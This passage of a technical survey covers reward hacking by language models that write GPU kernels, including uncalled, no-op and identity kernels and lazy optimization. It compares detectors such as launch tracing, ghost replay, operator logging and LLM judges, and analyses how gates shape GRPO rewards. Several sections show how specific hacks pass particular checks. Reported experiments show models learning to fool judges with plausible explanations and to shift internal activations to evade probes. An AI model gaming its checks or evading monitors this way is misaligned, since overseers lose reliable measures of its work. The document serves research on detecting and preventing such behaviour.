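In the closest experiment, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025, *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*) asked language models whether solutions to contest problems were correct, then asked again after adding an uncalled function to each program. The added function cannot change what the program does, so a reliable judge should give the same verdict.

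The verdicts did change, but in different directions for different models. On Python programs, GPT-4o became more likely to judge solutions incorrect. Its accuracy on correct solutions fell from 84.7% to 77.7%, while its accuracy on incorrect ones rose from 63.1% to 67.2%. Gemini 2.0 Flash became more likely to accept incorrect solutions, and its accuracy on them fell from 63.5% to 56.8%. The additions were large. In Python, the added functions were on average almost two-thirds as long as the original programs.

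These judges were asked only whether a program was correct, and a prompt that asks directly about unused code might get better answers. The result still matters for kernels, because an uncalled kernel is also a long piece of code that looks like serious work, and its presence might make the program more convincing to some judges.

Comments had an even larger effect. Adding the comment "correct code" reduced Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy on incorrect Python solutions from 80.7% to 65.3%. If a kernel judge has the same weakness, training could reward a model for adding reassuring comments. Deleting comments before judging would prevent this. Tehrani and colleagues already delete them, though to recognize programs they have evaluated before.

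Studies of other kinds of reward hacking report mixed results for judges. In *EvilGenie* (2025), a GPT-5 judge had one false positive and missed no known hacks on unambiguous contest problems, though the researchers expect larger programs to be harder to judge. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), two judges each matched human labels in 19 of 25 cases, but the researchers had deliberately focused on difficult cases.

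In Zhang and colleagues' audit of kernel programs, described in the previous section, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 gave the same verdict on about 91% of programs, but mostly because both accepted nearly everything. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, works out to only about 0.18. The two judges in *BAITBENCH* reached 0.87 on a different task. Low agreement means that at least one judge was often wrong or that the instructions left room for interpretation. But neither kernel judge was looking for uncalled kernels, so their disagreement is only weak evidence of how well judges would detect them.

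Liu and colleagues have a strong case on the narrow question of whether a kernel starts during the tests, even without an error rate, because recording the launches answers it directly. But a launch record doesn't show whether the kernel is useful or just copies a finished answer. A judge may be able to tell, so the objection is weaker for those programs.

Measuring how well detectors find uncalled kernels would not be difficult. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026) scores detectors of reward hacking against human labels. For kernels that never start, researchers could score detectors against launch records from the same programs instead.

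## Can it be detected by running the program?

Running a program can reveal dead code that is hard to find by reading it. If a kernel sits inside a branch, the grader can run the program on the test inputs and record whether the kernel starts, without working out whether the branch condition can ever be true. The result applies only to those inputs, as does the score. But a kernel can start without contributing anything, so other checks measure how long it runs or what happens to the output without it.

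### Recording launches

Liu and colleagues built a check of this kind into KernelGym, the environment in which they trained and tested Dr. Kernel. They modified the code path through which Triton launches kernels so that it records each kernel that runs. A minimal version could look like this:

```python
launched = []
original_run = triton.JITFunction.run

def recording_run(kernel, *args, **kwargs):
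    result = original_run(kernel, *args, **kwargs)
    launched.append(kernel.__name__)
    return result

triton.JITFunction.run = recording_run
```

An ordinary Triton launch passes through `run`, whether it comes from `forward`, a helper function or a dictionary of kernels. Launch tracing therefore works with dynamic dispatch, which causes errors in reachability analysis because that method follows names through the source code. Launch tracing also gives the correct result for the attention program from the second section, since the branch containing the kernel never runs and the list stays empty.

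KernelGym runs each program in both training and evaluation mode and marks it incorrect if no Triton kernel starts in either. A tracer that covered only one mode could record a launch that never happens in the mode the grader times.

The rule says nothing about what the kernel has to do, so one trivial launch satisfies it:

```python
@triton.jit
def touch(p_ptr):
    tl.store(p_ptr, 0.0)                  # writes a single zero

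class ModelNew(nn.Module):
    def forward(self, x):
        touch[(1,)](torch.empty(1, device=x.device))
        return torch.softmax(x, dim=1)    # PyTorch's operator
```

The kernel writes one number into a scratch tensor that nothing reads. If the softmax takes a few milliseconds, the extra launch adds only a few microseconds, which is within the timing noise. The program passes in both modes and runs as fast as the library.

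A trivial launch could also make the training-flag trick work again. A program could call `touch` in both modes but compute the softmax only in evaluation mode, returning its input unchanged in training mode. KernelGym also measures the running time in both modes, and a large difference would be suspicious, but the rejection rule that Liu and colleagues describe depends only on launches. Comparing the outputs in both modes would catch this program.

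Launch records can also include kernels that the model didn't write. PyTorch's compiler, `torch.compile`, generates Triton kernels, so a program that only compiled the reference implementation would launch some. Whether a tracer counts them depends on where it hooks into Triton. *KernelGenBench* similarly checks the logs of PyTorch's profiler for signs of Triton, and compiled library code might pass that check too. A grader could avoid the problem by counting only kernels whose names match functions defined in the submitted file.

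KernelGenBench covers six hardware platforms, but the profiler check runs only on NVIDIA GPUs because the other platforms lack an equivalent profiling tool.

### Measuring the kernel's share of the time

A program that launches `touch` has a profiling ratio close to zero, because its own kernel takes almost none of the total GPU time. KernelGym runs only one task at a time on each GPU, because other work would distort the measurements.

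A ratio of zero normally means that no generated kernel ran, so it gives the same information as an empty launch record. A low but positive ratio is harder to interpret. Suppose a task consists of a matrix multiplication that takes the library 3.0 milliseconds, followed by a bias and an activation function that take 0.4 milliseconds each. The reference needs 3.8 milliseconds in total. A program keeps the library's multiplication and fuses the other two steps into one custom kernel. The ratio and the speedup then depend on how fast that kernel is:

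| Time in the custom kernel | Total time | Profiling ratio | Speedup |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 ms | 3.2 ms | 6% | 1.19 |
| 0.4 ms | 3.4 ms | 12% | 1.12 |
| 3.0 ms | 6.0 ms | 50% | 0.63 |

The best kernel has the lowest ratio, because a faster kernel takes up less of the total time. The worst one has the highest ratio and makes the program much slower than the reference.

Some prompts give advice that leads to a low ratio. The KernelBench prompt in *GPU Forecasters* (2026) requires at least one custom CUDA kernel but advises the model to "keep a large `torch.mm` since cuBLAS is hard to beat". (`torch.mm` multiplies matrices, and cuBLAS is NVIDIA's library for such operations.) A model that follows this advice can easily produce a program with a ratio near 10%. A low ratio is therefore a reason to look at the program more closely, but it proves cheating only if the task forbids leaving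 the time-consuming operations to the library.

### Replacing the kernel with one that does nothing

The most direct test is to take the kernel away and see whether the output changes. *DRTriton*, which appeared in March 2026, does this by replacing each kernel with a no-op, the do-nothing stub from the first section's definition of "no effect". In outline:

```python
before = run(program, inputs)
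with replaced(kernels, do_nothing):
    after = run(program, inputs)
kernel_used = not same(before, after)
```

For the softmax program above, `before` and `after` are equal because PyTorch computes both. The test correctly reports that `touch` is unused, although the launch tracer accepted it. If `forward` returned the result of a real softmax kernel, the replacement would leave the output tensor unfilled and the two results would differ.

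DRTriton's verifier runs this test after a linter and a trial compilation, and before comparing the program with PyTorch on five random inputs. The same verifier selected the 2,026 examples on which the model first trained, so that set should not contain programs with an unused kernel.

The test's result can depend on whether it replaces a program's kernels all at once or one at a time. The program in the previous section that calls its bias kernel but not its multiplication kernel would pass if the test replaced both together, because the bias kernel affects the output. Replacing them separately would expose the unused multiplication kernel, but it would also flag any harmless leftover kernel. DRTriton describes the test as replacing "each kernel", which could mean either.

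KernelGenBench also uses substitution, which it calls "ghost replay". It runs the program, saves the outputs, replaces the function marked `@triton.jit` with a no-op in memory, and runs the program again. It flags the program if the outputs are identical. This caught the margin ranking loss program from the previous section. Unlike the text scan that also caught it, substitution would still work if the program computed the loss from simpler PyTorch operations.

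When models had up to five attempts per task, KernelGenBench's three checks (a text scan, ghost replay and the profiler check) together rejected 30 programs from six models. The checks run only on programs that have already passed the output tests. Judging from the six models' success rates, roughly 500 other programs passed everything, so the checks rejected 5% to 6% of the programs with correct outputs. With a single attempt per task, they rejected 13 programs, or about 4%. The text scan also rejects programs whose kernels do part of the work, so these percentages are not rates of unused kernels.

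Twenty-nine of the 30 interceptions came from tasks based on ordinary PyTorch operators. KernelGenBench suggests that shortcuts are easier on these tasks because PyTorch already has a function for each one.

### Extreme mutation testing

Software engineers remove code in a similar way to find out how good their tests are. In mutation testing, a tool introduces small faults into a program and checks whether any test fails. Extreme mutation testing removes the whole body of a function. *Will My Tests Tell Me If I Break This Code?* (Niedermayr, Juergens and Wagner, 2016) illustrates this with a calculator. A test creates a calculator with the value 0, adds 6 and checks that the result is even. The test runs the `add` function, but it would still pass if `add` did nothing, because 0 is also even.

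A method like `add` is pseudo-tested, meaning that at least one test runs it but no test fails when its body is removed. In *A Comprehensive Study of Pseudo-tested Methods*, Vera-Pérez, Danglot and colleagues (2018) found 2,540 such methods among the 28,808 they analysed in 21 Java projects, or 9%. The share in individual projects ranged from 1% to 46%.

Kernel grading has a check for each condition in the definition. A launch record shows whether the tests run the kernel, which software engineers call coverage, and substitution shows whether the tests depend on it. A kernel whose output the program ignores fits the definition, but a forgotten kernel does not, because no test runs it.

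When removing a method doesn't change the test results, software engineers usually assume that the method matters and the tests are inadequate, whereas a kernel grader treats the tests as adequate and the program as faulty. Either assumption can be wrong. Vera-Pérez and colleagues went through 101 pseudo-tested methods with the developers of three projects, who considered only 30 of the methods worth additional testing. One pseudo-tested method in the study has a purpose that the tests didn't cover. It raises an error if a caller supplies fewer than two values, but every test supplied more than two, so removing it didn't change the results.

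A kernel grader resembles a system test, which runs a large part of a program and often checks only the end result. In the study by Niedermayr and colleagues, the average share of pseudo-tested methods was 35% in projects with system tests and 11% in projects with unit tests, which check small pieces of code separately. The two groups contained different projects, so the type of test may not explain the whole gap. Still, a component that does nothing can more easily go unnoticed when a test checks only the end result.

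### Kernels that pass although they do no work

The limits of substitution described here and in the next part follow from reasoning about how the test works, not from measured error rates.

Removing a kernel that only copies its input leaves the output unfilled, so identity kernels pass the substitution test, as do kernels that add zero. The test shows that the program needs the kernel to deliver its answer, but not that the kernel computed it.

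A second run with a stub that returns its input unchanged could catch these kernels. The test would have to cover each input tensor that fits the output's shape, because the tester wouldn't know which one the kernel was meant to copy.

Sometimes, however, the task is to copy. KernelGenBench includes PyTorch's `clone`, which duplicates a tensor, so a correct kernel for it is an identity kernel. *Compaction-Aware Reinforcement Learning For Ascend Triton Kernel Generation* has a static rule against kernels that only store what they have loaded. That rule would reject a correct `clone` kernel too, unless the developers made an exception for such tasks. Woo and colleagues partly allow for this by instructing their judge to reject plain copying but accept a change of data layout as real work.

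Substitution also can't measure how much of the work a kernel does. In another KernelGenBench case, the task was to compute the Huber loss, a measure of prediction error that limits the influence of large errors. The program computed the loss for each element in Triton but left the final averaging or summing to PyTorch. Removing the kernel would change the result, so ghost replay would accept the program. KernelGenBench lists only its text scan as catching it.

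DRTriton shows that a program can pass when a generated kernel replaces only a small part of it. For long tasks, DRTriton adds a search that replaces a single sequence of up to five operators with a generated kernel and leaves the rest in PyTorch. On tasks with 20 operators, the model solved none without the search and 99% with it, although at least 15 operators in each solution still ran in PyTorch. This is a legitimate design, and 86% of the programs ran faster than the reference. But if a task required the model to replace all 20 operators, substitution would not detect that most of them still ran in PyTorch.

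*Mind the Gap* (2023) makes a similar objection to extreme mutation testing. Removing a whole method reveals blatant gaps in the tests but misses subtler ones that smaller changes would expose. For kernels, the smaller change could be removing individual calculations. The group normalization kernel from the fourth section squared its input and then discarded the squares, so deleting the squaring would not affect the output, even though deleting the whole kernel would.

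### Genuine kernels that look unused

Substitution can also go wrong in the other direction. A genuine kernel usually writes into a tensor that the program has just created with `torch.empty_like`, which reserves memory without clearing it. The following sequence of events is then possible:

1. In the normal run, the kernel writes the right answer into a piece of memory.
2. The grader saves a copy of the answer, and PyTorch releases the memory for reuse.
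3. In the second run, `torch.empty_like` receives the same piece of memory, with the old answer still in it.
4. The no-op leaves it untouched, and the program returns the right answer.

The outputs match, so the grader marks the kernel as unused. *Kevin* reported a grading fault with the same cause but the opposite effect, in which leftover values from the reference made an incomplete kernel look correct.

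The remedy is to fill every new tensor with a marker value before the no-op runs. A grader can do this by temporarily replacing `torch.empty_like` and similar functions with versions that write the marker. The obvious marker is NaN ("not a number"), the value that computers use for undefined results, because a correct answer rarely contains it. But NaN also spreads through arithmetic, which creates a loophole:

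```python
def forward(self, x):
    y = triton_softmax(x)
    z = torch.softmax(x, dim=1)
    return z + 0 * y
```

The kernel contributes nothing here, since `0 * y` is zero for any finite `y`. But zero times NaN is NaN, so a NaN marker changes the output and makes the kernel appear to be used. A finite marker such as 1 avoids this problem, although it might happen to equal the correct answer.

In extreme mutation testing, Niedermayr and colleagues replace a method that returns a whole number with two versions, one returning 0 and the other 1. They count the method as pseudo-tested only if all tests still pass with both versions. *Extreme mutation testing in practice* (2021) classes the method as partially tested if the tests pass with only one. A kernel grader could likewise run the substitution twice, filling new tensors with 0 the first time and 1 the second, and report the kernel as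 unused only if the output stayed the same both times.

Markers don't help with a kernel that overwrites its own input. The ReLU task from the second section draws all its inputs between 0 and 1, where ReLU changes nothing. If a correct kernel sets negative numbers to zero in the input tensor itself, replacing it with the no-op leaves the tensor unchanged. That is already the right answer, so the kernel looks unused. As with the calculator, the problem is the test inputs, and adding negative numbers would fix it.

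Random operations cause the reverse error. KernelGenBench includes `bernoulli` and `poisson`, which draw random numbers. Two runs of a program for either operation normally give different outputs whether or not the kernel does anything, so an unused kernel could pass. The grader would have to reset the random seed before each run.

### Recording library operators

The checks so far test whether the kernel contributed to the answer. A grader can also test whether PyTorch did, since most of these programs get their answer from it. This too is a proposal based on how PyTorch works rather than on an experiment.

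PyTorch sends each operator call through a common dispatcher, and a grader can install a hook there that logs every call while the program runs. If a softmax program runs its own kernel, the log might contain only `empty_like`, which creates the output tensor. If the program defines a kernel but never runs it, the log would also contain PyTorch's softmax operator.

Such a log records calls that text rules can miss, like `x.softmax(dim=1)` and `a @ b`, because these also reach the dispatcher. It would also show the averaging or summing step in the Huber loss program, which substitution misses.

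The hook could block an operator by raising an error instead of logging it. The program would then have to compute the answer in its own kernel or fail. The grader would still need a list of permitted operators, because even a genuine kernel needs tensors to write into. *Compaction-Aware Reinforcement Learning For Ascend Triton Kernel Generation* enforces such a list by reading the code, and allows only functions that create tensors or change their shape.

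Neither a logged operator nor a low profiling ratio proves cheating. If the prompt advises the model to keep `torch.mm`, an honest program's log will contain a matrix multiplication. On such tasks, the grader could compare the program's log with the reference implementation's. A program that calls all the same compute-heavy operators on tensors of the same shapes probably hasn't replaced anything important.

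The log also doesn't record work done outside PyTorch. A program could call cuBLAS directly through `ctypes`, Python's interface to compiled libraries, or compute values on the CPU and pass them to the kernel as a table. The text scan in KernelGenBench blocks `ctypes`, and the static check for Ascend kernels blocks some precomputed tables.

### Which check catches which form

The table compares the checks on all the forms from the second section. Its entries apply when each check supports the kernel's language, substitution replaces all kernels at once and uses the two number markers, and the task forbids leaving the main computation to the library. The text search looks only for a kernel definition. The profiling ratio is a number rather than a verdict, so its column shows the value to expect.

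| Form | Text search | Reachability | Launch tracing | Profiling ratio | Substitution | Operator logging |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline kernel, with no custom kernel in the file | Caught | Caught | Caught | 0 | Nothing to replace | Caught |
| Forgotten kernel | Missed | Caught | Caught | 0 | Caught | Caught |
| Ghost optimization | Missed | Missed | Caught | 0 | Caught | Caught |
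| Working kernel behind a shape check (the ReLU case) | Missed | Missed | Caught | Undefined | Caught | Missed |
| Faulty kernel with a library fallback | Missed | Missed | Caught | 0 | Missed | Caught |
| Unused output | Missed | Missed | Missed | Low or high | Caught | Caught |
| No-op kernel | Missed | Missed | Missed | Low or high | Missed | Caught |
| Identity kernel | Missed | Missed | Missed | Low or high | Missed | Caught |
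| Lazy optimization | Missed | Missed | Missed | Low | Missed | Caught |

Several of these results are surprising:

- **Baseline kernel and substitution:** A test that goes through the kernels in a file one by one finds no fault in a file without any. DRTriton avoids this because its linter first requires at least one kernel.
- **The ReLU case and the profiling ratio:** The program returns its input without using the GPU at all, so the ratio is zero divided by zero.
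- **The ReLU case and operator logging:** The shortcut calls no library operator, so the log is empty.
- **Faulty kernel and launch tracing:** The tracer has to record a launch after it succeeds, as the code above does. If it recorded the attempt, a kernel that failed to compile would count as having started.
- **Faulty kernel and substitution:** The no-op raises no error, so the library fallback never runs. The program returns an unfilled tensor, the output changes, and a kernel that never worked appears to be essential.
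- **Unused output, no-op and identity kernels and the profiling ratio:** These kernels can take a large share of the GPU time if they process large tensors, so a high ratio doesn't clear them.
- **Lazy optimization and operator logging:** The log shows the costly operators that the program left to PyTorch. Under KernelBench's own rules, which allow partial replacement, the same log entries could come from a legitimate program.

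## What happens when the checks become part of the reward?

The simplest way to use a check in training is as an eligibility gate, which gives zero reward to any program that fails. Under GRPO, a gate that catches every uncalled kernel discourages the model from writing them, provided that genuine attempts sometimes succeed. The gate doesn't penalize programs that pass with a trivial kernel, and these remained common in the best-documented kernel experiment.

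### The group of eight with a gate

In the earlier example, a model writes eight programs for one prompt. Six are honest attempts at a kernel, one of which passes, and two leave their kernel uncalled and return the library's result. Without a gate, all three passing programs score 1. If a gate catches both uncalled kernels, only the honest success scores:

$$\text{mean} = \frac{1}{8} = 0.125, \qquad \text{std} = \sqrt{0.125 \times 0.875} \approx 0.331.$$

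The successful program now gets an advantage of about +2.65, and the other seven get −0.38 each. The six honest attempts average

$$\frac{2.65 - 5 \times 0.38}{6} \approx +0.13,$$

compared with −0.43 before. The uncalled kernels drop from +1.29 to −0.38. The next table repeats the calculation for other numbers of honest successes.

| Honest attempts that pass (of 6) | Average advantage of an honest attempt | Advantage of an uncalled kernel |
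| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +0.13 | −0.38 |
| 3 | +0.26 | −0.77 |
| 5 | +0.43 | −1.29 |
| 6 | +0.58 | −1.73 |

If no honest attempt passes, all eight rewards are zero and the group produces no update. The gate then prevents training from reinforcing uncalled kernels but doesn't discourage them. It discourages them most on tasks where the model already writes working kernels and so least needs a shortcut.

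### Partial credit and imperfect gates

A developer who doesn't fully trust a detector might reduce a suspicious program's reward instead of cancelling it. Suppose the penalty removes 70% of the reward, so each uncalled kernel scores 0.3. The group's mean is then 0.2. Each uncalled kernel still gets a positive advantage, about +0.3, while the honest attempts average about −0.1, so the update still reinforces the hack.

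When a group contains two kinds of program, the kind with the higher average reward gets a positive average advantage. Honest attempts average 1/6 here, so giving dead-code programs any credit above about 0.17 preserves the incentive to write them. On a task that no honest attempt solves, any credit preserves that incentive, and the advantage is +1.73 however small the credit, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation.

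A gate that misses some uncalled kernels works like partial credit. If it catches a share *d* of them, their average reward is 1 − *d*. Let *h* be the share of honest attempts that pass the output test and *f* the share of those that the gate wrongly rejects. The hack remains the better choice on average whenever

$$1 - d > h(1 - f).$$

If one in six honest attempts passes (*h* = 1/6) and the gate never wrongly rejects a kernel, it must catch more than 83% of uncalled kernels. If only 2% of honest attempts pass, it must catch more than 98%.

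### Training Dr. Kernel with and without the check

Liu and colleagues tested the effect of a gate by switching off their launch check, which marks a program as incorrect if it starts no Triton kernel. They first fine-tuned Qwen3-8B-Base on about 8,000 sequences in which GPT-5 wrote and revised Triton programs over five turns. During reinforcement learning, the model made 16 attempts of up to three turns at each task and received error messages and timing data between turns.

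Liu and colleagues evaluated every version on Level 2 of KernelBench with the check on, so a hack counted as a failure even for the model trained without the check. That model's training saturated after about 50 steps. When the check was used in training, fast_1 kept improving for much longer.

This is good evidence that the check helped the model learn to write useful kernels. It is weaker evidence of how the check helped, because the paper gives no count of hacks for the run without the check. The paper also doesn't mention repeated runs, and reinforcement learning results can vary a lot between runs.

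The three-turn design probably made the check more important, because each turn's return is the sum of the rewards from that turn onwards. Suppose the first program fails, and the next two each define a kernel but call the library instead of using it. Without the check, those two programs each score about 2, with one point for correctness and one for a speedup of 1.0, so the first turn gets a return of about 4. With the check, all three turns get a return of zero.

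Liu and colleagues also replaced GRPO with a leave-one-out method, which compares each attempt with the average of the others:

$$A_i = G_i - \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i} G_j.$$

Here $G_i$ is the return of attempt *i*, and *N* is the number of valid attempts at that turn. This formula doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so a lone hack with a return of 0.1 gets an advantage of 0.1 instead of a large one. Reducing a hack's reward therefore has more effect than under the GRPO formula used above, but the hack's advantage is still positive.

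For the larger model, Dr. Kernel-14B, the share of Level 2 programs that failed the check fell from about 20% at the start of reinforcement learning to about 3%. Pointless kernel launches could explain part of this drop, but not all of it, because the smaller model also produced many more programs that ran at least 1.2 times as fast as PyTorch, and adding an extra kernel beside a library call wouldn't normally produce that speedup.

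### Lazy optimization after the gate

Even with the check, fast_1.2 on Level 2 stopped rising after roughly 100 steps, while fast_1 continued to climb. The model was finding more programs that were only slightly faster than PyTorch. The reward encouraged this because the check cut the score for a kernel that was never used from about 2 to 0, but a lazy program, with a real kernel for a trivial step, still scored about 2.

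Liu and colleagues first suspected that training was unstable. The software that generated programs and the software that updated the model assigned slightly different probabilities to the same text, so they discarded samples where the probabilities differed too much. Training became steadier, but the highest fast_1.2 score did not improve.

They then changed what the reward measures. The new reward adds the profiling ratio, PR, which is the generated kernels' share of total GPU time:

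$$R = C + C \cdot \text{speedup} + C \cdot \text{PR}.$$

*C* is 1 for a correct program that passes the launch check and 0 otherwise. A second remedy, profiling-based rejection sampling, removes low-ratio programs from the training data. It keeps each program with probability

$$p = \text{clip}\left(\frac{\text{PR} - 0.3}{0.1},\, 0,\, 1\right).$$

A program with a ratio of 30% or less is always dropped, one at 35% has an even chance of being dropped, and one at 40% or more always stays.

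The two remedies can conflict, as in the earlier example of a matrix multiplication followed by a bias and an activation function. That program leaves the multiplication to the library and fuses the other steps into one kernel.

| Time in the custom kernel | Profiling ratio | Speedup | Reward with PR | Chance of being kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 ms | 6% | 1.19 | 2.25 | 0% |
| 0.4 ms | 12% | 1.12 | 2.24 | 0% |
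| 3.0 ms | 50% | 0.63 | 2.13 | 100% |

The reward ranks the programs correctly, though the differences are small. The sampling rule discards the two fast programs and keeps the slow one. This is a deliberate tradeoff to push the model towards the time-consuming parts of a task, but it is a serious drawback when the library's multiplication is already hard to beat.

Liu and colleagues argue that the speedup term prevents a model from gaining reward by making its kernels slower. Some algebra shows when this holds. Let *T* be the reference's time, *k* the time in the generated kernel and *L* the time in the rest of the program. Ignoring the cap on speedup and any time outside the GPU,

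$$\text{speedup} + \text{PR} = \frac{T}{L+k} + \frac{k}{L+k} = \frac{T+k}{L+k}.$$

If the kernel replaces some of the reference's work, *L* is normally smaller than *T*, and a slower kernel lowers the reward. But with an identity kernel, the library does all the work, so *L* equals *T* and the sum is exactly 1 for any *k*. The ratio term offsets the slowdown from copying, and the program scores 2, the same as an idle kernel without a gate.

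The copying kernel can also survive the sampling rule. It is certain to be kept if it takes at least two-thirds as long as the library call, which is plausible for layer normalization, where moving data takes most of the time. The launch check would accept it too. Liu and colleagues don't report that their model produced such a kernel, and the calculation shows only that their reward allows one.

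### The effect on fast_1.2

Adding the two profiling remedies raised fast_1.2 substantially above what stable training alone had reached. Liu and colleagues show this as a training curve and give exact figures only for the complete method. The table compares the 8B model after fine-tuning with the finished models, all on Level 2. The last column is one published figure divided by the other.

| Model | fast_1 | fast_1.2 | Share of faster programs that reach 1.2x |
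| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tuned 8B model, before reinforcement learning | 8.8% | 5.6% | 64% |
| Dr. Kernel-8B | 46.0% | 20.0% | 43% |
| Dr. Kernel-14B | 49.2% | 25.6% | 52% |

The launch check, training over several turns, the stability fix and the two profiling remedies together produced the rise from 5.6% to 20.0%. The last column suggests that small gains were still common, since more than half of Dr. Kernel-8B's programs that beat PyTorch did so by less than 20%. Some of these may be good kernels for tasks with little room for improvement, so the column doesn't measure laziness.

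A version of the sampling rule with a hard cutoff at 30% did worse than the gradual one. Liu and colleagues' explanation, that the gradual rule keeps borderline programs that would otherwise be lost, contradicts their own formula. Both rules drop everything below 30%, and between 30% and 40% the hard cutoff keeps every program while the gradual rule drops some. The difference must have another cause, or the two runs may have varied by chance.

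Trivial kernels also score lower against a stronger baseline. When Liu and colleagues compared programs with the output of `torch.compile`, which already fuses many small operations, Dr. Kernel-14B's fast_1 on Level 2 fell to 23.5% and its fast_1.2 to 1.9%. GPT-5 scored 22.1% and 3.6%. Tehrani and colleagues use this compiler as the baseline in their training reward, so a program that only speeds up one small step relative to ordinary PyTorch receives less reward.

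### A gate for each task

The iCoder-27B project, published in September 2026, had to deal with copying kernels directly. An AI coding agent, Codex running GPT-5.6 Sol, managed most of the training. Human experts supplied general procedures, including the option to use a gate, and the agent decided which behaviours counted as exploits and where to apply each gate.

The project's first reward had led the model to delegate work behind a nominal Triton wrapper or to copy finished answers with identity kernels. Yang and colleagues reject a graded penalty because it would still leave "a positive direction toward these exploits." The agent instead gave a program reward only if it passed three checks: there was evidence that a kernel launched, and separate detectors found no identity kernels and no delegation.

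It first applied all of them to every task, and the delegation gate then rejected valid KernelBench answers with genuine speedups, because KernelBench permits partial replacement. The final version applies the delegation gate only to tasks that forbid delegation. The reward levels are:

| Program | Reward |
| --- | --- |
| Correct and more than 1.05 times as fast as the reference | 1.0 |
| Correct, but not that fast | 0.5 |
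| Compiles, but gives wrong results | 0.2 |
| Fails to compile | 0.05 |
| Fails a gate | 0 |

Under the uniform gate, a fast and correct program that sensibly left one operator to the library was wrongly rejected and scored lower than code that didn't compile. Training on these scores would have steered the model away from some of its best answers.

The small rewards for failed attempts allow an update even when every program in a group fails. Suppose that in a group of eight programs, three compile but give wrong results, three don't compile, and two fail the gate. No program is both correct and eligible, so a pass-or-fail reward would produce no update. With iCoder's reward levels and its version of the advantage formula, the programs that compile but give wrong results get an advantage of about +1.18, those that don't compile get −0.48, and those that fail the gate get −1.04.

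The drawback is that the model earns some reward for kernels that merely compile, which had already caused trouble in *Kevin*. On hard tasks, a model could learn to write wrong kernels for a reward of 0.2 instead of fake ones for full reward. That would be a better failure because the output test still catches it, but the model wouldn't produce working kernels.

The top reward level also has a gap. On KernelBench tasks, a kernel that just clears the threshold with a speedup of 1.06 earns the same full reward as one with a speedup of 3, so the formula gives the model no incentive to optimize further.

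A check that runs inside training also needs a rule for its own failures. A GPU crash can prevent the grader from detecting a launch that would have happened. If the grader scored the missing launch as zero, it would penalize a genuine program as a hack. Yang and colleagues retry after such failures. If there is still no verdict, they give the program a value of −1, which is a marker and not a reward. The training code leaves these programs out of the group's mean and standard deviation and gives them no advantage.

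During reinforcement learning, the share of correct programs on KernelBench rose from 40% to 61% on Level 1 and from 60% to 74% on Level 2. Yang and colleagues don't report how often the gate caught a program, and they don't publish a run without it. The results are consistent with an effective gate but don't show how much of the gain came from it.

### Does the behaviour disappear, or does the model evade the check?

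A check used as a gate rewards every program that passes, including those whose dead code it fails to detect. Results from some of the kernel projects are consistent with this. Uncalled kernels appeared despite AutoTriton's linter, and lazy optimization persisted despite Liu and colleagues' launch check. But KernelBench's rules allow lazy kernels, so their persistence isn't clear evidence that the model learned to evade the check.

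The best controlled evidence concerns a different hack, in which a solution overwrites the function that tests it. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems where this was possible. A solution that passed its tests earned a reward of 3.0, plus 0.5 for compiling. They then added monitors that penalized suspected hacks, including a language model judge and a probe, which is a small classifier applied to the trained model's internal activations.

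They ran each setup ten times with different random seeds. Most runs with a simple penalty from either monitor still ended in reward hacking. An earlier comparison, *Steering RL Training* (2025), had more encouraging results for penalties but used only three runs per setup. The kernel papers' training results deserve similar caution until someone repeats them.

The monitors failed partly because the model learned to exploit their mistakes. When the model was trained against the judge, more of its hacks came with explanations that made them look legitimate. Models trained against a probe first exploited the probe's existing errors, then changed their internal activations in ways that lowered the probe's score. A monitor's accuracy before training was therefore a poor guide to how accurate it would remain.

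Wong and colleagues also built artificial monitors by flipping a random share of the true labels, so the errors had no pattern that the model could learn. At 70% and 90% accuracy, these monitors matched or outperformed real monitors that had been at least as accurate before training. With the 90% version, a hack received a reward of 3.5 but drew a penalty of 3 nine times out of ten, for an average of 0.8, while an honest attempt received about 1.25.

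### What carries over to uncalled components

Kernel gates make the less favourable kind of error. A launch check catches nearly every kernel that never starts but accepts nearly every kernel that copies a finished answer. Even if the check classified 95% of a model's current programs correctly, that figure would be a poor guide to its accuracy after training, because training can change which forms the model writes. In the inequality above, *d* needs a separate value for each form, and one form with a low value is enough to keep hacking worthwhile.

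Comments and explanations can influence a language model judge but not a launch check. Tehrani and colleagues' gate combines a fixed rule, reachability analysis, with a language model judge, so only the judge has this weakness. Woo and colleagues' judge is a version of Qwen3 235B, the model that Wong and colleagues used for their main experiments. The kernel judges have one advantage over the judge in the test-overwriting experiments, which was given no description of the loophole, because their prompts describe known hacks.

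Stronger judges helped. Models trained against GLM 5.1 solved 19.4% of the test problems honestly, compared with 12.7% for those trained against Qwen3 235B, although the two judges had performed similarly before training. Letting judges reason before giving a verdict improved one and made another worse.

Using a second judge to audit the results isn't a reliable safeguard. In three runs, the accuracy of the judge used in training fell by 43%, and the accuracy of three judges not used in training fell by between 30% and 34%. A kernel project would do better to keep a different kind of check out of the reward. For instance, if the reward includes launch tracing, the project could use substitution or a log of library operators to check whether the model has moved on to kernels that run but don't contribute to the output.

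Information about the detector can also leak to the model. Tehrani and colleagues give their model an evaluation tool that explains why it flagged a program and how to avoid the problem, but they currently use the tool only after training. During training, these explanations could help a model write a genuine kernel or find a version that merely gets past the detector.

The choice between penalizing and discarding programs also matters. Discarding gives the model less information about the monitor, and with probes it prevented the change in internal activations. But it doesn't discourage hacking. Models could still exploit hacks that the probe already misjudged, and discarding brought no benefit with the language model judge. Liu and colleagues' sampling rule likewise discards programs with a low profiling ratio, so it works best alongside a reward that is also lower for those programs.

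Penalties have to be strong enough to stop the hack without dominating the reward. In the test-overwriting experiments, light or infrequent penalties didn't stop it. With the probe penalty, the model sometimes optimized mainly to reduce the penalty. When the penalty grew with the probe's score and had twice the weight of the correctness reward, 40% of runs degenerated into wrong answers. A gate that often rejects legitimate kernels could pose a similar risk, since avoiding the gate might then matter more than solving the task.

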